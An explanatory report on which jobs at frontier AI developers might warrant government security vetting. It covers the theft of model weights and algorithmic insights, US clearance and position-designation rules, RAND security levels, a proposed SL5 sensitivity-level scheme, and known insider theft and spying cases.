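# Which roles at a frontier AI developer would need government vetting

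## What is government vetting, and what would it protect at an AI developer?

In government vetting, a state investigates a person to decide whether to trust them with a job or with certain information. Its best-known form in the United States is the security clearance, which intelligence officers and many employees of defence contractors need to read classified documents. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They are private firms and decide for themselves whom to trust, except in classified work. Their models now matter enough to national security that several groups want some of the developers' staff to pass government vetting, or something close to it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes matching the depth of the check to each employee's access, with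 the closest scrutiny for the few people who could move raw model files or disable a model's safeguards.

Any such scheme rests on a view of what a thief would take from an AI developer, and of who the thief might be.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model and alter it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything a developer spends on computing power, data and engineering. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

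A thief avoids that cost and needs only two more things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words of text. The other is the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts before training, which a capable thief might work out from the file itself. The owner also loses control over how the model is used. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that a thief can strip out the safety training that a developer adds before release. The owner can't get the file back either. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

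The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, which helps the defender because a copy in progress is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the full set of weights.

Algorithmic insights don't have the bulk of model weights. They are non-public techniques and know-how that improve AI models or make them cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its work on weights, sorts them by the stage at which they help. Some improve training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, and others make the finished model run faster or give better answers. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

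About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Over a year, that compounds to 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, so a developer can get nearly three times as much from the same chips. A rival that stole a year's worth of unpublished improvements would gain about as much as it would from tripling its hardware, which matters a good deal to a country that cannot buy the best chips.

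Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after much cheaper training, which supports the claim that good methods can make up for scarce hardware. The example is not evidence of theft, and the saving was smaller than the well-known figure of $5.6 million suggests. That figure covered only the final training run, while outside analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

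Stolen weights therefore give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make later answers more useful. A rival that obtained the method before publication would have had no new model that day, but every language model it built afterwards would have been better. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, and without them would have to sell it to someone better equipped. The gain also depends on how soon other researchers find the same method, which may take weeks or years.

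Weights and insights also leak in different ways. Thiergart describes an insight as something that can be a couple of lines of code, and the experts RAND consulted thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call. The people who could leak weights are those who can access or move the files, or change the systems that guard them. Anyone who has understood an insight could leak it, and that group is usually larger and harder to list.

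### How the United States vets a person

Nobody can apply for a US security clearance on their own. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that a federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, either because the job requires access to classified information or because the agency considers the position sensitive. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. The agency runs initial checks on identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, which they can withdraw at any time.

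Next, an investigator verifies the questionnaire, collects records and, for the more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95 per cent of these background investigations. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency, not the investigator, decides the case using common national guidelines known as SEAD 4. The guidelines include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, all of which bear on whether someone could be recruited or pressured. Agencies may add a polygraph or a psychological examination, and one agency may accept a risk that another would not.

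A favourable decision used to hold for five to ten years before the next investigation. The government now enrols everyone it has vetted in continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking databases for warning signs such as criminal activity, suspicious financial transactions or foreign travel. Vetted people must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour in others, and complete a new questionnaire every five years. Continuous vetting may be as useful to an AI developer as the first investigation, because a researcher with a clean record at hiring can run into debt or meet a foreign intelligence officer three years later.

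Clearances come in three levels, based on how much disclosure could damage national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Sensitive Compartmented Information is a further designation that gives Top Secret holders access to particular bodies of information that the government controls separately. A clearance at any level only makes a person eligible for access. To see a given document, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that their duties require that specific information. If an AI company lets every cleared researcher open every code repository, it has adopted the investigation without the need-to-know rule, which limits the harm one bad clearance decision can do.

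Two other checks are easy to confuse with a clearance. One is the public-trust determination, which covers jobs that involve no classified information but in which poor judgement or misconduct could still harm the government's work or public confidence in it. A government agency makes this determination as part of deciding whether a person is fit to work for the government or on its behalf. An engineer who trains a commercial model works neither for the government nor on its behalf, so this check does not apply to her job as it stands.

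The other is the employer's own background check, here called company screening. A company can confirm a degree, look up public court records and monitor what staff do on its systems. It cannot search the government's closed databases or intelligence files. Its conclusion binds no one else, and passing gives a person no government status.

Under the sponsorship rule, a frontier AI developer cannot obtain clearances for its staff on its own, even if it offers to pay for them. A government agency must first agree that the job is sensitive or requires classified information, and a company's unreleased model is not classified just because it is valuable.

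### The attackers and the security levels

Whether government vetting is worthwhile depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes, called operational capacities, each with a rough limit on people, time and money. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should stop.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation | Level meant to stop it |
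|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | SL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
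| 4 | 100 people with mixed skills, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state services | SL4 |
| 5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

The figures describe a single operation, not the organisation behind it, so a skilled group that puts little effort into a target may mount only a class 2 attack. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, so a frontier developer could face one without being anyone's highest priority.

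SL5 is defined more cautiously than SL4: a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most attacks of its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group trying to make SL5 attainable for American developers. A year and a half ago, in May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of those developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

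The levels also rest on judgement. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published cases, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights, using WSL for levels of weight protection and ISL for levels of insight protection. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as WSL4 with ISL2, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights. RAND presents both sets of levels as benchmarks. They describe what it would take to stop a given attacker and don't require any company to do so.

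RAND puts insiders in class 3 on this scale, alongside criminal gangs, because a robust defence against either costs about the same. An insider has little money or hacking skill, but may be a senior member of the research team with broad access to sensitive systems. The grouping suits an employee who acts alone, out of anger or for profit, but fits poorly when the employee is working for a state.

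RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", or getting one's own agent hired. Each class of attacker also has the capabilities of the classes below it, so a class 4 or 5 attacker can combine an insider with its other methods. For example, an intelligence service working with the disgruntled researcher can tell him which file is worth taking, supply a device to move it, and have its hackers break into systems he could not access himself. Controls designed to stop a researcher acting alone may not stop one who has this help.

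Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried more about human intelligence operations than about any other category of threat. In RAND's scheme for insights, their main defence against a planted employee at ISL4 is to divide information into compartments, so that the agent reaches only one part of it. They concede that detecting the agent remains difficult. Government vetting enters only in the ISL5 benchmark, which lists cleared personnel, or an equivalent process, for specific insights. They call this a more direct but imperfect defence against planted operatives.

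### The law in December 2026

No published US law appears to require government vetting of AI company staff who do no classified work. The nearest thing to a federal policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies and allows them to offer assistance, including with personnel vetting. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

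Other recent measures also stop short of a duty. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its first deadlines are the end of December for hiring outside auditors and January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). In mid-June, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one enacted federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concluded, from a comparison running to June, that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. Government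 vetting of staff is not an existing industry practice.

The answer could change depending on a framework that the White House called for in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed on 2 June. Under this voluntary framework, developers would give the government early access to their most capable models, subject to insider-risk requirements among others. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it sets any conditions for a developer's own staff.

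Export-control law already restricts some employees' access to technology, but it does so by nationality rather than by vetting. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country and may need a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreign person could access two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Because such a rule involves no inquiry into the person, it can exclude a trustworthy foreigner and admit an untrustworthy citizen.

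## How can anyone decide that a job needs vetting?

US agencies grade a job before they investigate the person who will hold it. This step, called position designation, considers only what the duties would allow any holder to do. The US Army tells its managers that a job can be sensitive without access to classified information. An AI developer's most valuable files are mostly unclassified, so a test based on classified access would miss almost all of its staff.

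The grade determines how deep the investigation goes. Knouff (2026) warned in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, a memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), that a grade set too low adds risk, because the person gets less vetting than the duties call for. A grade set too high wastes money and investigators' time. In April 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to correct its grades for some IT jobs, which it had rated as low risk even though their holders had direct access to systems containing research data, infrastructure information and staff records. It now treats every IT job as at least moderate risk. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a job that looks like routine support but includes control over everyone's accounts.

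### The federal grading system

*Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), Part 1400 of Title 5 of the federal regulations, covers federal jobs whose holders could, because of the nature of the job, have a "material adverse effect" on national security. It sorts these jobs into three levels according to the damage a holder could do. This is the text in force in August 2026, as given in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

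| Level | Potential damage | Jobs at this level include |
|---|---|---|
| Noncritical-sensitive | Significant or serious | Jobs that need a Confidential or Secret clearance; jobs with no classified access but the same potential for damage |
| Critical-sensitive | Exceptionally grave | Jobs that need a Top Secret clearance; jobs with no classified access but the same potential for damage |
| Special-sensitive | Inestimable | Jobs that need access to Sensitive Compartmented Information; jobs that an agency head places above critical-sensitive |

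The regulation lists 21 kinds of critical-sensitive job, and several resemble jobs at an AI developer. The list includes senior managers of key programmes and people who run critical infrastructure and could compromise it alone and undetected. The entry most relevant to model weights covers people with unlimited access to, and control over, unclassified information, which may be a company's proprietary information. That entry applies only if disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage, and it fits someone with custody of the weights better than a researcher who can read part of the code.

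Each of these entries depends on an earlier judgement about damage. OPM's *Position Designation Tool* defines exceptionally grave damage as "extremely serious harm", which is little help to an official deciding whether the theft of an AI model would qualify. Someone in government would have to decide how much damage the theft would do before anyone could grade the jobs involving the model.

Officials grade jobs with an online form. NBIS's *Position Designation Tool (PDT) User Guide* (2020), from the government's background-investigation service, sets out four steps:

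1. The official selects the job's national security duties from a list and chooses a level of damage for each one. If the official selects nothing, the form records that the job has no such duties.
2. The official does the same for public-trust duties.
3. The official adjusts the score for the reach of the programme and for how closely someone supervises the work.
4. The form gives the final grade, the type of investigation and the questionnaire the person must complete.

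If the official chooses exceptionally grave or inestimable damage in step 1, they skip steps 2 and 3. The job then requires a Tier 5 investigation, the deepest kind, and the SF-86, a long security questionnaire.

This shortcut would matter at an AI developer. For example, a developer might require two engineers to approve every movement of model weights. Officials account for supervision and other controls in step 3, but an official who chooses "exceptionally grave" in step 1 never reaches that step. The official would have to consider the two-person rule in step 1, when judging how much damage one engineer could do.

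Supervision is also weak in much research work. OPM's lowest category of supervision describes a person whose superior reviews the work only occasionally and probably lacks the technical expertise to judge it. Many senior researchers at an AI developer may work this way.

The grade also depends on who fills in the form. Under the procedure in the Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity*, the hiring manager fills it in and the result is then validated. Validation is useful because a manager who wants to fill a vacancy quickly has a reason to choose a lower grade. That temptation would probably be stronger at an AI developer competing for a few dozen researchers.

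None of this binds a private company's commercial staff. Part 1400 applies to federal jobs, and agencies may extend it to contractors' jobs where the law allows. Still, OPM's system covers any job whose holder the government will investigate under its common investigative standards. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued jointly by OPM and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, require agencies to grade every position and record the result. If an agency ever vetted AI staff under the common standards, it would probably start with this form.

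The regulation also affects people who already hold a job. If an agency raises a job's grade so that it needs a deeper investigation, the agency has 14 working days to start one. Meanwhile it must decide whether the holder can keep doing the sensitive work. The rules are stricter for new recruits. They may not start a special-sensitive job before the investigation, and an agency may let them start a critical-sensitive job before it only in an emergency. A developer that adopted these rules all at once could lose the use of many of its engineers while they waited for a decision. When OPM proposed the federal rules, 24 of the 29 written comments opposed them.

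Part 1400's rule on rechecking is still in force but lags behind current policy. It requires a new investigation at least every five years for sensitive jobs without classified access. Knouff's memo told agencies to end periodic reinvestigations, consistent with federal policy, and rely on continuous vetting instead.

### Five sensitivity levels for AI companies

The SL5 Task Force has proposed a system that an AI developer could use to grade its own jobs without the government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have the company give every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which the company has decided need SL5 protection. The company would review each level once a year and whenever the position's duties or access changed significantly.

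| Level | Access that defines it | Rescreening | Monitoring | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Not defined in the draft | Between 13 and 18 months | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Not defined in the draft | Between 13 and 18 months | Heavier than SenL-2; no details in the draft | Reporting foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
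| SenL-4 | Not defined in the draft | Between 13 and 18 months | Heavier than SenL-3; no details in the draft | Giving notice of travel; acknowledging the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custody of model weights | Every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of activity on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The table has gaps because the draft leaves the full definitions to a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (November 2025), and gives an address for it on the task force's website. A company could classify its sales staff and the custodians of its model weights from the draft alone, but it would need the framework to classify most of its researchers and engineers.

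The levels differ more in the depth of the checks and in the duties than in how often people are rescreened. Over ten years, a person at SenL-1 would be rescreened about seven times and a person at SenL-5 about nine times. Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire but checked only against sources that a private company can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators would also interview the person and their referees. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the text, applies the 18-month and 13-month intervals only where the company does the vetting, and leaves rechecks under a government partnership to the government's own rules.

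The duties also give the company information that rescreening might miss. An engineer at SenL-3 who meets a foreign official at a conference would have to report it soon afterwards, while the next rescreening might be a year away. This relies on the engineer's honesty, but if the company learns of an unreported meeting in another way, the failure to report it is a warning sign.

### Access, knowledge and authority

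A job can give its holder the power to cause a loss through access, knowledge or authority, and a company needs a different remedy for each. The SenL levels are based only on access.

Access is the ability to open, copy or change protected material. It includes indirect access, such as the power to add oneself to the list of people who may read a file. A company can withdraw access within minutes and log how people use it.

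Knowledge is what a person has learned and can repeat. The company cannot withdraw it, and a researcher who resigns takes it to the next employer. Passing it on may leave no trace on any company system. The main control is to limit who learns the information.

Authority is the power to make other people act. Someone with authority can order a transfer, approve an exception to a security rule or choose who runs the security team. They may have no permissions on any sensitive system, so they may not appear on a list of people with access.

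Most senior jobs combine access, knowledge and authority. The head of a training team, for example, may have permission to read a model's weights, know how the company made them and be able to tell an engineer to copy them to another system.

A system based on access alone could miss some jobs that need vetting. Thiergart and colleagues list research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model among the assets to protect, but their levels depend on access to models and infrastructure. A researcher who invented an important training method but had no access to either might get a low grade, unless the separate framework covers such cases.

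Part 1400 covers more jobs because it judges them by the damage they could do. It names senior managers and policy-makers, who could do damage through their authority. It can also cover jobs involving unclassified knowledge, through its general entry for jobs that could do exceptionally grave damage without any classified access. Because it is so broad, two officials may grade the same job differently.

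### Four tests for a post

A company or an agency could grade a job by asking how much harm its holder could do alone, how fast they could do it, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether a technical control could remove their ability to do it.

"Alone" here means without help from anyone else inside the company. An engineer who gets equipment and instructions from a foreign intelligence service still acts alone, because no colleague has to cooperate. Part 1400 similarly singles out people who could "independently" compromise dangerous materials or weapons designs. A post fails this test only if one holder could cause a serious loss alone. If the holder would need a colleague's approval, the grader should look at how carefully colleagues check such requests, since approval given out of habit adds little protection.

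The federal system does not treat speed as a separate factor, but how quickly someone could do harm determines whether a company can step in. A thief could copy two terabytes of model weights, or 16 trillion bits, in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. At a million bits a second, the copy would take about 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a physical limit on outgoing data, although they have not yet settled the figure. The limit would not slow down a researcher who described a new training method in conversation.

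The chance of detection depends on who controls the evidence. A log of file transfers is a good check on a researcher, but a poor one on an administrator who can edit the log. Timing also matters, because an alarm that sounds a week after weights are stolen may help to identify the thief but can't undo the loss.

A technical control may remove the power altogether, and a company should try this before it decides to vet. Vetting produces a judgement about how a person will probably behave, and the person can change. If nobody in a post can copy the weights, the company no longer depends on that judgement for this risk. But controls need people to run them. When a company takes the power to approve transfers away from 50 engineers and gives it to an approval system, whoever administers the system gains some of that power, so the company has to grade the administrator's post too.

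There is no formula for combining the answers. A job deserves a high grade only if the person in it could do great harm alone, and the case is stronger if the harm would be quick and hard to notice. An effective control lowers the grade, sometimes enough that ordinary company screening is sufficient.

### Six posts compared

The illustrative grades below are for a hypothetical developer that keeps its weights on restricted systems but lets most researchers read most of its research code. They assume the government has decided that the theft of the developer's best model, or of its full training method, would do exceptionally grave damage. The grades use the federal names, but no agency has graded these posts, and a company with different systems could reasonably grade them differently.

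| Post | Main source of power | Grade today | Control that might lower it | Grade with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity administrator | Indirect access | Critical-sensitive | A second person approves every change to permissions; the administrator cannot edit the logs | Noncritical-sensitive |
| Interpretability researcher | Access | Critical-sensitive | Analysis runs inside the restricted system and only small results leave it | Noncritical-sensitive |
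| Pretraining researcher | Knowledge | Critical-sensitive | Compartments limit what each researcher learns | Noncritical-sensitive for most; critical-sensitive for those who know the full method |
| Data-centre technician | Physical access | Noncritical-sensitive | Encrypted storage and a constant escort | Not sensitive |
| Chief executive | Authority | Critical-sensitive | No access to weights; a second officer approves security exceptions | Critical-sensitive |
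| Sales manager | Little of any kind | Not sensitive | None needed | Not sensitive |

An identity administrator manages accounts and permissions. She may have no reason to open a weight file, but she could give access to herself or to an account that a thief controls. This would take minutes, and she might be able to hide the change. Requiring a second person to approve such changes removes much of the danger, provided that the administrator cannot also create that person's account.

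An interpretability researcher studies the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Thiergart and colleagues list this work among the tasks that need direct access to weights. In their design, though, every program has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run in the most protected area. The researcher could then send in an analysis and get back a result without ever holding the weights. This would slow the work, especially for researchers who explore a model by trying one idea after another.

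Reasonable graders would disagree most about the pretraining researcher, who works on the first and largest stage of training. Even with the full method, a thief would still need the means to use it, which is a reason for a lower grade. But the researcher could pass the method on in a conversation that nobody would notice, and no technical control can make her forget it. Compartments would limit what new recruits learn, but would do little about a colleague who, after five years, already knows how everything fits together.

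The vetting grade a technician needs depends on who the attacker is. Encryption makes a stolen drive almost useless to a criminal gang, and tampering with a running machine takes skill and time, but a state could supply both. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a state's top-priority operation, and they would require anyone who enters the secured rooms without an escort to hold SenL-5, a much higher grade than the one in the table.

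The chief executive keeps the same grade because the available controls remove only part of the executive's power. The company can easily close the executive's account on the systems that hold the model weights. Requiring a second officer to sign security exceptions also helps, but an executive who can dismiss that officer may still get the signature. Staff would see an improper order, but they might not recognise it as improper, since giving orders is the executive's job.

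The sales manager's grade is right only as long as the company controls access to its documents. If someone posts a full description of a new training method on an internal site that all staff can read, the sales manager can learn much of what the pretraining researcher knows. The sensible response is to restrict the page, since vetting the whole sales team would cost far more and still leave the description open to all other staff.

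## What jobs did insiders hold in known cases of theft and spying?

A job's grade depends on what its holder could do. This section looks at public cases of theft and spying by insiders. Very few happened at frontier AI developers, and the rest come from other technology companies, US intelligence work and the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

### Cases at technology companies

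Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres. According to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the chips, the software that ran them and the AI models they supported. Google gave access to the files he took only to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

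Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding moved more than 500 confidential files into a personal account. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that this got him past Google's system for spotting data leaks. The files came to more than two thousand pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the charges did not concern model weights.

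While Ding was copying the files, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he then founded his own company in China. He didn't tell Google about the offer or the company. On some days when he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office so that he seemed to be at work.

Google noticed a new upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then checked his network history and found the earlier files, more than 19 months after the first upload.

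A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of that proof but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

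Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department is seeking to reinstate the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Unless an appeal changes the result, the best-documented theft from a frontier AI developer counts as a commercial crime, not as spying for a state.

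In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, in a case that has not yet reached trial. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The FBI alleges that security footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, says the room was for executives and that Alfozan had worked on the product team since July 2025.

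Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations. His trial is due to start on 20 January, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors and the defense dispute whether a foreign state was involved. Prosecutors have alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, but they have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer wrote in a motion for his release that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation is complete. A judge approved his release on a $1 million bond in November, according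 to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Some technology cases involve only a rival company. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, took trade secrets as he left for Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*), but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. In August 2025 the AI developer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The complaint gives only xAI's account, so it is weak evidence of what happened.

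Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, of looking up users' private details and passing them to Saudi officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. The users included dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, and neither man was authorised to look at the data, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running, and Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with media organisations and public figures in the Middle East. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges.

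### Cases in government work

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at a Hawaii site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. For much of that time he was a systems administrator. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he had taken about 1.5 million documents and used his administrator's access to search colleagues' personal network drives. The NSA did not stop him before journalists began publishing the documents in June 2013. Snowden identified himself as their source that month.

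Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and his clearance and account also let him read the intelligence reports on them. From 2022 he posted classified material to a small group on Discord, a chat platform. The Air Force's inspector general later found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and had told him to stop, but had not reported everything they knew to security officials. The leak came to light in April 2023, after copies had spread to other sites. Teixeira pleaded guilty and received 15 years in prison.

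Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, worked on the theory of implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb. Hall was 19 when he first gave the Soviet Union information about the same design. The two men spied separately, and neither appears to have known that the other was a spy.

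US codebreakers identified both men several years later from encrypted Soviet messages; the laboratory's own controls had not exposed either of them. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison in Britain. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial could have revealed that the United States was reading the messages. The public learned his name only in the mid-1990s, when the NSA released the messages.

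### The cases compared

| Person | Job | Relevant access | What they took | How it came to light | Known government vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer | Files he needed for his work | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | Google heard of his talk to investors and checked old logs | None |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (accused; denies the charge) | Product engineer | Entry to the building, but no authority to use the room | No loss shown | OpenAI found the device | None |
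| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Leading self-driving engineer | Files from his own project | Confidential project documents | A supplier's misdirected email helped prompt a lawsuit | None |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter (accused; not tried) | Site reliability engineer | User data he did not need | Private details of users | Twitter confronted him | None |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Media partnerships manager | User data he had no authority to look up | Private details of users | FBI investigation | None |
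| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Systems administrator for much of the period | Colleagues' files, through administrator access | About 1.5 million documents | He went to journalists | Top Secret clearance |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Network technician | Intelligence reports he did not need | Classified reports | Copies spread online | Top Secret clearance |
| Klaus Fuchs, Los Alamos | Theoretical physicist | The research he worked on | Bomb design | Codebreaking | British clearance, which the US accepted |
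| Theodore Hall, Los Alamos | Physicist | The research he worked on | Bomb design | Codebreaking | Wartime clearance |

Eight of the nine insiders in the table had technical jobs. Alzabarah, Snowden and Teixeira ran or maintained systems. Ding, Alfozan and Levandowski were engineers who built products or infrastructure, and Fuchs and Hall were research scientists. None of the nine was a chief executive or a director, and none took model weights, so the cases are not direct evidence about the people who guard weights.

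The count is weak evidence that technical jobs are riskier than others. If seven in ten employees at a company are engineers, about seven in ten of its thieves will be engineers even when the job makes no difference. Comparing the risk of two jobs requires knowing how many people held each one without stealing anything, and these employers have not published those numbers. The nine cases are also famous ones, not a random sample. In a less famous case, an engineer took more than 3,600 files on missile-detection technology and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Adding that case would raise the share of engineers but would not make the comparison any sounder.

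The pattern probably also reflects which kinds of theft are easiest to detect. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads because its systems had logged them. He would have left no such record if he had explained the same designs to his business partners from memory. Fuchs and Hall handed over much of what they knew in meetings, and might have remained unknown if the Soviet Union had encrypted its messages properly. Researchers may therefore be under-represented among the known cases, as may executives, who learn a great deal in meetings.

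### Which cases did the most damage?

Fuchs and Hall arguably did the most damage. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design that both men had described. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, although Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it. The two men passed on far fewer documents than Snowden took, but they understood the material and could pick out what mattered. The Soviet Union also had a weapons programme ready to use the information.

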